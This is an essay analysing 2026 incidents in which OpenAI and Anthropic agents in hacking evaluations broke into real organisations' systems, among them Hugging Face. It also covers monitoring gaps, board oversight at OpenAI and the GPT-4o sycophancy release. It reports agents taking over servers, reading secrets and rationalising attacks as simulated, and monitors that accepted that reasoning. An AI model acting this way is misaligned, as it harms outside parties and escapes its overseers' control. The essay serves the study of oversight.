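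An investigator could narrow this down by checking whether the same responders worked on both 27 June and 5 July. If they did, they already knew about the message board when they found the compromised server, and either did not connect the two or did not tell the leaders about the connection. If different people responded, the information about the message board may have stayed in a closed ticket.

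OpenAI also describes its own fault in two ways. In the technical report it says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in the blog post published the same day it says they "should have". OpenAI accepts only in the blog post that people had enough information to act.

### How OpenAI learned of the attack

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn its own agents were responsible until about a week after the break-in.

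By then people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet, use a server to move through the network, and take that server over. Someone who knew all of this and read Hugging Face's announcement might well have wondered about a connection. But perhaps nobody knew all of it, a pattern Turner found before many disasters. It is also easy to overestimate how obvious the connection was, since human attackers use automated tools too.

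At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity linked to the package server. Responders again traced the activity to ExploitGym, and this time they began stopping the runs, at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents took control of one of the machines running the server and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

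Nobody yet suspected a link with Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted the company to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation and had seen the name of OpenAI's package server in its records. The overseers then understood what had happened, largely because Hugging Face had kept good evidence.

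OpenAI's staff traced the alerts of 27 June and 19 July to the same test but made opposite decisions. The agents were doing far more alarming things by 19 July, so the difference doesn't show that the June staff were careless. It shows that staff recognised the danger once it was severe enough, but hadn't understood early on where milder behaviour could lead.

### Anthropic's open connection

People at OpenAI saw warning signs and misread them or failed to pass them on, whereas at Anthropic nobody may have seen anything. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environments, which an outside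 partner called Irregular had provided, were misconfigured and had internet access.

Anthropic started looking because of OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It had reviewed 141,006 runs and found that the models had broken into real systems in six of them. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins either.

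In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which showed that the problem predated April. Anthropic's first review had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and they had missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found these runs in August, about seven months after the incident, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

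There was plenty to notice in the four incidents, which involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models wrote out their reasoning as they went, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote that its target was a real company. But Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally it only had software review a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

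Anthropic does not give the size of the sample. A random tenth would have had about a 48 per cent chance (0.9⁷) of including none of the seven runs. Even if the sample had included one, reviewers might have missed it unless they had thought to look for internet access, which Anthropic believed was blocked.

So this looks like a failure to notice the problem, which raises the question of who decided what to check. Anthropic says that carefully validating every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring during them, would have helped. Neither takes exceptional intelligence. Anthropic also attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Perhaps each company thought the other had closed it, in which case they also failed to share information.

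The evidence that nobody noticed is incomplete, however. Anthropic says that neither company knew of the misconfiguration, but someone could have seen strange traffic without knowing its cause. In August, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had observed anomalous activity before 23 July. In a follow-up letter on 2 September, he wrote that Anthropic had not addressed this question and asked it again, citing OpenAI's late-May observation as a reason. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and who was responsible for reading them. If an engineer saw the traffic and considered it unremarkable, Anthropic's case would look much more like OpenAI's.

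### Noticing first, understanding later

Anthropic found its first three incidents within a day of starting to look, but took more than a month to reach its present view of them. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had written that they thought their targets were part of the exercise, and Anthropic largely accepted that explanation.

By September, Anthropic thought that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. It had re-run parts of one incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It blamed its early reading partly on wanting to disclose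 the incidents quickly.

This was a competence limit in the sense that the investigators had the important transcripts but misjudged what they meant. The mistake did little damage because Anthropic had already stopped the tests. An overseer who knows that a model has reached the internet can stop it without knowing why it carried on. She needs the better explanation when she decides whether a repair is enough, as OpenAI's staff did on 7 July.

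Human reviewers at Anthropic also misjudged warnings during training. The company's automated monitors flagged some training environments as flawed, for instance because a model could earn rewards in them by cheating. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some of these flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in use too long. By spring 2026 the company was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them. During a freeze that began in April, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its main training mix. These dismissals resemble OpenAI's decision of 27 June more closely than the hacking incidents do, since a person looked at a real warning and decided it needed no action. Workload also seems to matter, because reviewers with a long queue have less time for each flag.

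### A missing tool or a missing judgment

OpenAI now runs software that reads its models' chains of thought and alerts staff when it finds dangerous behaviour. OpenAI says that if this software had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That account makes it sound as if the failure came from a lack of monitoring tools.

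But OpenAI already had many of the monitoring tools it needed. It says it was monitoring chains of thought in many of its training runs and in a significant majority of its internal use of coding agents. It had not applied the monitors to these evaluations. Either someone decided that the tests did not need them, or no one considered the question. OpenAI may have assumed that a test in a sealed sandbox was already safe, which would be a mistake about where the danger lay. Anthropic left a similar gap in its own monitoring, so the mistake may have been common. The computing power required is another possible explanation, since OpenAI says it now uses significantly more for monitoring.

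The estimate of more than a day may also be too favourable. OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident, but it doesn't say how much of that improvement went into the system it now uses. A monitor that engineers have adjusted in response to one incident should do well when tested on that incident, but may do worse on the next.

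A day's notice would also have been much less than OpenAI had. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and people investigated it and let the run continue. An extra alert on 10 July would have helped only if the person who answered it had understood more or had been working under a different rule.

The new monitors probably would have helped responders understand what was happening. An alert about a network scan shows that one machine is probing others, and a responder has to work out the rest. The agents' written reasoning was often explicit. One agent wrote that it was attacking a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized". A responder who saw that sentence would not need unusual intelligence to recognize that something was wrong.

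OpenAI has also changed the rule. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June the on-call staff apparently asked whether they had to stop the run, not whether it was safe to continue. Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position the night before the Challenger launch, when they argued against launching but had to prove that it was unsafe. Under the new rule, a responder who is unsure has to stop, but the rule gives less protection against one who is sure and wrong. The staff on duty on 27 June had an explanation for what they saw, and if they thought attack-like behaviour was normal in a hacking test, they might have called the alert a false positive under the new rule too.

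Automated monitors can make the same kind of mistake. Anthropic tested several of its newer monitors on its three main incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but some that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident. They accepted the model's argument that its environment was simulated, and so classified its actions as causing no real harm.

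## Whether those who saw the problem had the information and authority to act

An overseer who reads an alert correctly must also be able to act on it. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's responders stopped the ExploitGym runs, so at least some of them had that ability. On 27 June, on-call staff had advised that a run could continue, and it isn't clear who would have decided if they had advised stopping it. Questions 3 and 4, on whether the knowledge reached someone with authority and whether that person could act, cover gaps like this one.

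### Signs of practical authority

Formal authority is usually easy to find because organisations write it into bylaws, policies and job descriptions, but practical authority shows only when somebody uses it or tries to. An investigator can start by asking who could have stopped a test or a release without the agreement of the people who wanted it to continue. A responder who can cut off an agent's access herself has more practical authority than one who has to ask the research team to do it, even if the same policy covers both.

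Past use of a veto is better evidence of authority to act than the written rule. If nobody has ever used the veto, perhaps nothing deserved one, or perhaps everyone knew it would fail. A halt that everybody wanted is also weak evidence. The most convincing precedent is a case where an overseer halted something expensive over a senior colleague's objection and the decision held.

What happened to an employee after she challenged someone also matters, because her colleagues will have drawn conclusions from it. But people lose their jobs for many reasons, so the investigator has to compare her with colleagues who otherwise acted as she did but challenged no one.

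It also matters who decides what overseers see. A board that learns about its chief executive mainly from him may have full authority to dismiss him but never learn of grounds to do so. Its lack of information is then also a lack of power, because he can keep the board from acting without defying it. The leaders who didn't know about the agents' message board in July 2026 also lacked information, but there is no sign that anyone deliberately withheld it.

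### What the directors said Altman had kept from them

The best-known test of authority at an AI company is the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. The board governed a nonprofit that controlled the business. Its six members were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a research centre at Georgetown University. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. The board's reason, announced by OpenAI (2023) on 17 November, was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and had made it harder for the directors to do their job.

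The announcement contained no examples, but Toner gave some the following year. Fortune (2024) reported that she told a podcast the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and accused Altman of withholding information and sometimes "outright lying to the board". Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* adds that, by her account, Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had lied to other directors while trying to get her removed.

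Some of this later became sworn evidence in Musk v. Altman, which went to trial in California in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and funded its early work, had sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. In video testimony, Toner repeated the point about ChatGPT and said she was used to the board not hearing about things, according to the Daily Journal. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", the Piedmont Exedra reported.

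Two senior executives supported them. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

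These four witnesses' accounts are not all independent. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and that it had not occurred to him to speak to the other people the memo named. Murati described her own complaints as entirely about management. Altman denied under oath that he was dishonest. No court has decided who was right, because the jury rejected Musk's claims as filed too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

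### Five days in November

Four directors signed the dismissal on 16 November and named Murati interim chief executive. Much of what is known about the days that followed comes from trial exhibits that Field describes in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Murati's concerns had helped persuade the directors to act, but she did not tell her staff so. Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see "which way the wind would blow" and did not grasp that her own support would have done much to legitimise the decision.

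McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". By Sunday, 19 November, the board was looking for someone else to run the company. Murati texted Altman that the directors were convinced he had to go, and that she hoped Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, could "help undo this". The same messages show that Murati, whom the board had appointed, had already reversed its decision by rehiring Altman, and that D'Angelo knew.

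The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. He had not seen the case against Altman either, and threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. Nadella offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI, and more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* (Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2023) puts the whole staff at 770. Murati's signature came first, and Sutskever signed too. He later testified that he had changed sides to save the company from destruction.

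On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. In return, the directors got an investigation by an outside law firm, WilmerHale, and Altman came back as chief executive without a board seat. He rejoined the board the following March, when the investigation ended.

### The case for a lack of power

A week after Altman's return, Lostri and colleagues attributed the affair to the board's lack of power. The board had fired Altman "as was its right", but could not make the decision hold against opposition from the staff and Microsoft. Lostri and colleagues concluded that companies cannot regulate themselves through clever legal structures and that governments will have to regulate them.

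One objection is that nobody could have forced the directors to give in, since they could have kept Altman out and let the employees leave. Sutskever testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. If it could be, the board had a real option, though one most people would find very unattractive, and its decision to give in looks more like a limit of incentive.

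But that option probably would not have achieved what the directors wanted. Altman, Brockman and most of the researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have had any authority over them. Lostri and colleagues make the same point about Altman's dismissal, which nearly moved him from a company with some checks on him to one with fewer. An overseer does not have practical authority over an activity if all she can do is move it outside her control.

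Some of the pressure on the board came from people who shared its concerns but thought the dismissal had made things worse. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she had signed the letter because she expected Microsoft to care even less about safety.

### The case for a lack of information

The directors said that Altman controlled what they knew, and the board wrote in a statement during the crisis that his lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise OpenAI as it was supposed to. This account explains the months before November 2023 well, because a director who learned about the company's biggest product from social media could not have objected to its release.

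A lack of information explains the events after 16 November less well. The directors had heard enough to vote for dismissal, and no further fact about Altman would have stopped Microsoft from offering jobs to OpenAI's staff. By then, mostly other people lacked information. The board asked employees to accept a new chief executive based on one vague sentence, and Shear wanted evidence before he would stay.

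WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the board's announcement had stated its reasons accurately, and that the decision to remove Altman came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That can be true even if, as Toner has said, Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes. The directors may not have thought any particular model was dangerous, but may have doubted that they would find out if one were.

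Nobody has established that the board was trying to stop a dangerous release in November 2023, which limits what the case can show about preventing harm. The case is still evidence about whether overseers could enforce a decision, even if dismissing Altman was a mistake. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The review also has limits. WilmerHale was investigating the previous board but reported to a committee of the new board, and that committee recommended endorsing Altman's return. OpenAI published a summary but not the full report (OODA Loop, 2024).

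### The case for poor execution

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. He also said he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

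The directors' failure to foresee a revolt was a serious misjudgement, and it affected everything else. If they had foreseen one, they would have wanted Murati's public support in writing before they acted, prepared a fuller explanation for the staff, and perhaps called Nadella before he heard the news from somebody else. The employees' letter complained about the process and about the board replacing Murati after two days.

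When each person chose probably mattered a great deal. An employee who expected OpenAI to survive had good reason to stay, and one who expected most colleagues to leave had good reason to join them. Either expectation could have been self-fulfilling. The interim chief executive was the first to sign the threat to leave. If she had instead told the staff on the first day that she had raised the same concerns herself, fewer people might have signed, and each missing signature would have made the threat less believable to the others.

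But the directors had reason to hurry. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and testified that he had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with him. Four of six votes was the smallest possible majority, so the vote would have been tied if Altman had won back one director.

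Better preparation would therefore have made the plan harder to keep secret. If the directors had consulted ten more people, each with a 10 per cent chance of telling Altman, the plan would have had only about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of staying secret. Interviewing the witnesses named in Sutskever's memo, preparing Microsoft and recruiting a successor would each have meant involving more people. A board that can only dismiss its chief executive by surprise already has weak practical authority over him, so some of the poor execution resulted from the board's lack of power.

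### Whether more skilled directors could have won

More skilled directors might well have done better. They could have hired a law firm to investigate Altman openly, which a board can do without deciding to fire him first. That would have given up surprise but produced findings that employees and investors could not easily dismiss. They might also have found allies. Sutskever testified that over the same weekend the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and that practical obstacles quickly ended the idea. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive than he was. Toner has publicly disputed this, which shows how far two participants' memories of the same call can differ after two years.

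Even skilled directors would have faced Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and could hire its whole staff. They would have needed Microsoft to stay neutral, but Nadella firmly supported Altman. A fair guess is that better execution would have given the board a reasonable chance of keeping Altman out, but would not have made it safe for the next board to try.

The directors mainly lacked political skill, the ability to predict how people will react and to line up support beforehand. This only partly overlaps with intelligence. Removing a popular founder was new to these directors, but experienced corporate lawyers had seen it before and could have told them to expect a fight. Sutskever, a celebrated scientist who knew the staff well, still misread them. Reasoning ability would have helped, since an able outsider might have worked out from Microsoft's position alone that the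 employees would have somewhere to go, but the board could also have hired a consultant to point this out.

Political skill also helps most when the other side has less of it. Greater ability would have helped the directors if only they had it, but if Altman and Nadella had been equally enhanced, they would have found a counter-move sooner.

Other signs also suggest that the board had little practical authority. No earlier board had dismissed OpenAI's chief executive and made the dismissal last. Altman controlled much of what the directors knew. Three of the four directors who voted to remove him lost their seats, and Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her during the crisis (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). The most likely diagnosis is that the board lacked the power to act, a problem its inexperience made worse, after a longer period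 in which it had lacked information.

### OpenAI's structure since 2023

In March 2024, OpenAI added three directors with experience of running large organisations, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline could give directors information that does not pass through the chief executive, provided that the reports reach them. Campbell testified that she worried about the new directors' lack of safety experience. The changes addressed the diagnosis that the board was inexperienced much more directly than the diagnosis that it had too little power.

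In October 2025, OpenAI restructured under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, which became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, all of whom also sit on the company's board except Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. California had given the Foundation a year to add a director who was not on the company's board, and Christiano was appointed on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

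Christiano has spent much of his career on AI safety, so he probably has the knowledge and intentions the job requires. His authority is more doubtful. If he and Kolter opposed a release that the other nine directors wanted, they would lose the vote. They could still ask awkward questions, put their objections in the minutes, or resign in public. Christiano could resign only once, though his resignation would attract attention.

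One possible advantage of the overlap between the boards is that directors who also sit on the company's board should see more of what the business is doing than the independent directors of 2023 did. But the same people have to weigh the Foundation's mission against the interests of the company's investors, so OpenAI may have made its directors better informed and less independent.

The agreement also requires the Foundation to give its Safety and Security Committee enough staff and resources. The coalition Not For Private Gain has questioned whether the Foundation does so, pointing out that the committee consists of a handful of part-time directors. Part-time overseers depend heavily on what staff prepare for them. The most useful evidence about the committee would be a case where it delayed a release that executives wanted, with a record of whether it learned of the danger from the executives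 or from someone else.

### The disputed end of the preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain the risk. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and described the change as streamlining before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The next day OpenAI told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked for comment first, and the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

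Both sides agree that senior staff in separate teams are now responsible for separate risks, so they disagree partly about whether that arrangement still counts as a team. The *OpenAI Report Card* includes preparedness among the four safety teams it says OpenAI has dissolved, so whether four is the right number depends on that question. It also places the change just before the Hugging Face attack, whereas the Financial Times placed it afterwards. If the Financial Times is right, the reorganisation cannot have contributed to the attack.

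Practical authority depends less on the name than on who can object to a release. Constantin argued that no single team now sees all the risks together. That would be a serious loss if a model were slightly worrying in several areas and too dangerous overall, because each specialist might approve her own part. But Jain receives reports from all the specialists and could combine them herself. Whether the change weakened oversight depends on whether she can delay a release on her own judgement, and whether the head of the old team could.

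### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and on an attempt to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

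Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press and say they followed the company's rules as they understood them. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported that they also individually described what OpenAI had told them.

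| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | He tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
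| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. In their statement, which the Financial Express published, they denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. They agreed with the letter that models should remain monitorable, and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem was wider than their contact with an outside evaluator.

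The denial is weak evidence, because OpenAI would deny retaliation whether or not it had retaliated. Its refusal to give details is also hard to interpret, since employers often keep such matters private for good reasons. The researchers' account is specific, but it comes from people who are defending their reputations and may not know everything the investigation found. Support for a slower pace of development cannot by itself explain the dismissals. Wang coined the term "pacing" for that idea, but by the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition that made it popular.

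The most useful dispute to investigate is whether the rules were clear, because documents could answer that. An investigator would want the written policy from the summer of 2026, the dates it changed, and any record of OpenAI disciplining other employees who shared similar material with outsiders for commercial reasons. Retaliation would be a much more likely explanation if OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from those employees, while the researchers' account would look weaker if it had dismissed them too.

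Even a justified dismissal can reduce an overseer's practical authority if colleagues misunderstand the reason for it. An outside evaluator such as METR may have a contractual right to information, but it still depends on employees to explain what the information means and what else to ask for. If those employees believe that Korbak lost his job for talking to METR, they will probably say less. The three researchers reported that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Interviewing those colleagues, or comparing how often safety staff contacted outside evaluators before and after the dismissals, would test this better than the researchers' report does.

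The letter also gave the Safety and Security Committee a chance to show what authority it has. It could ask for the full investigation file, interview the three researchers and tell the staff whether the decision was sound, without publishing private details. If managers refused to hand over the file, or the committee accepted a summary they had written, it would be in a similar position to the 2023 directors, who had to judge Altman largely by what he chose to tell them.

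## Whether those who could act chose not to

An overseer who has the facts and the authority to act may still decide not to, which is the subject of question 5. The motive to release quickly can't by itself explain why executives ignored one warning and acted on another, because AI companies almost always have that motive, even when they delay. Yet critics often conclude that greed caused a harm because the company stood to gain from a quick release and harm followed.

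### What would show an incentive limit

An investigator needs evidence that a particular decision-maker received a warning specific enough to act on and understood it. The evidence must also show that she could have acted, knew roughly what acting would require, and had a competing reason not to act, which she stated or revealed by her behaviour.

Understanding of the danger is usually the hardest to show, because few people write it down. But someone who has understood a warning tends to ask how likely the harm is, or argue that it is unlikely. A pattern of decisions can reveal a competing reason. If a manager approves every request for extra testing except in the two weeks before a release, the release date is probably influencing her, whatever reasons she gives.

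A harmful decision can also be an honest misjudgment or a defensible trade-off. In the earlier example, where the loss from a delay was 3 and the possible harm was 50, a manager should delay only if the probability of a real problem is above 0.06. If the probability is 0.04, releasing is defensible, though 4 in 100 such releases will cause harm. The true probability there was 0.1, so releasing was not defensible, and the diagnosis depended on whether the manager believed that figure.

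Some managers disregard a warning without forming any estimate. A manager who is too busy to think about the warning has an attention problem, but one who avoids thinking about it because she might then have to delay the release has an incentive limit. Refusing a quick, easy check is good evidence of avoidance.

### The warnings to OpenAI's executives

Frenkel and colleagues report in The New York Times that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack to say the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols in response. They said staff had raised similar concerns for months, and the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly.

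This is unusually direct evidence of an incentive limit, because the executives gave a competing reason, the schedule. If they had thought the monitoring was adequate, they would probably have said so. But they may have believed that the sandboxes would contain the agents, and mentioned only the schedule because the employees were asking them to change it.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. He did not dispute the exchange in his reported remarks.

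The account relies on unnamed employees who had no permission to speak. The Times viewed messages containing the warning, so that part is more reliable than a recollection, which hindsight could have distorted. But it is unclear from the article whether the reporters saw the executives' answer in writing or only heard about it, and the employees may have chosen which messages to share. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.

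The Times does not name the executives who answered. Employees told it that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. If Brockman or Stuckey wrote the answer, he could probably have ordered more monitoring. A less senior executive might have been working to a release date set by someone else. That would be a power limit, and the investigator should then look at whoever set the date.

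The resources needed to act are easier to estimate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute needed for its new monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute (the computing power used to run the models) being monitored. Suppose hacking tests used 2 per cent of the company's inference compute. Monitoring all of them would then have added 0.4 per cent, plus the engineers' time. The executives could have used much less by monitoring only the most dangerous tests. That makes the schedule a weaker excuse, unless nobody suggested this to them.

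Running tests quickly also made them harder to oversee. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, at high speed, producing more data than employees could keep up with. By telling staff to hurry, the executives made the problem described in the emails worse.

### Whether the warning named the danger

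The employees did identify the missing safeguard, which was monitoring, since OpenAI had not applied its monitors to the hacking tests. It is less clear whether they identified the danger. According to the Times, they were worried about monitoring both to gauge how sophisticated the models were and to secure them, and securing a model can mean stopping an agent from escaping or protecting the model from theft.

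An executive could have acted on the warning without predicting the attack on Hugging Face. A building manager who learns that the smoke alarms are off should turn them on, even without knowing where a fire might start. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring". He said this after the attack on his own company, but the precaution was basic, and OpenAI already applied it elsewhere.

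The employees had reported a gap in monitoring that somebody could have confirmed in an afternoon, so it is not a good defence that executives at a large company receive many warnings, most of which come to nothing. It would be a good defence if the employees had only predicted a disaster, because executives cannot stop work for every prediction.

Other warnings at OpenAI were about security. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated report from November 2026, cites five people who said staff had raised concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, mainly that outsiders, including foreign governments, could steal information about OpenAI's technology. In 2023 a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote an internal memo entitled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he shared with some board members after a hacker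 broke in.

Nobody predicted in those warnings that OpenAI's own agents would attack another company, so an investigator should not count them as further notice of the July attack. The closest was a complaint that OpenAI did not regularly review the security of its sandboxes, which employees often modified for their work, but the concern was about outside attackers. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security, but this was their interpretation of its motives. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly.

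Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, told the Times that the incidents were "in some sense" specific to OpenAI. He blamed what seemed to be very bad security and "sloppy model training practices", though he added that other AI companies were not much better. If the problem was specific to OpenAI, competition between laboratories cannot fully explain it, because OpenAI's rivals faced the same competition. "Sloppy" could describe people who did not know how to do better or people who were rushing.

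The reported exchange is the strongest public evidence that incentives limited OpenAI's oversight before the attack. But we lack evidence that the executives understood how dangerous an unmonitored test could be.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please the user. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update.

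Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour gave generally good results, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to the new version. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

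OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update, citing positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

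OpenAI's account most naturally suggests a misjudgment. The warning was vague, most of the evidence pointed the other way, and the company reversed the decision within days. Joanne Jang, then its head of model behaviour, said OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI had also expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, so a short delay would probably have done it little harm.

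The same account can also support an explanation based on incentives. OpenAI used expert testers because they might catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests missed, then overruled their doubts because those tests looked good. A model that users like keeps them coming back, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to give users' approval more weight than the testers' unease. It had less commercial reason to build a sycophancy test that might block popular updates, which may help explain why staff discussed sycophancy for so long without having one.

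The users' approval was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of ratings to judge the result. A reviewer could have missed this problem because she did not think it through or because she wanted the update to pass, and the published account would look the same in either case.

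Judged by the four requirements, the case for an incentive limit is weak. The testers gave no specific warning, and there is no sign that anyone who approved the update recognised the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI could have delayed, but the measure it cited for going ahead was a legitimate measure of quality as well as a commercial one. Misjudgment is therefore the more likely explanation for the release itself. Incentives may have had more influence earlier, when OpenAI decided which tests to build and how much weight to give each.

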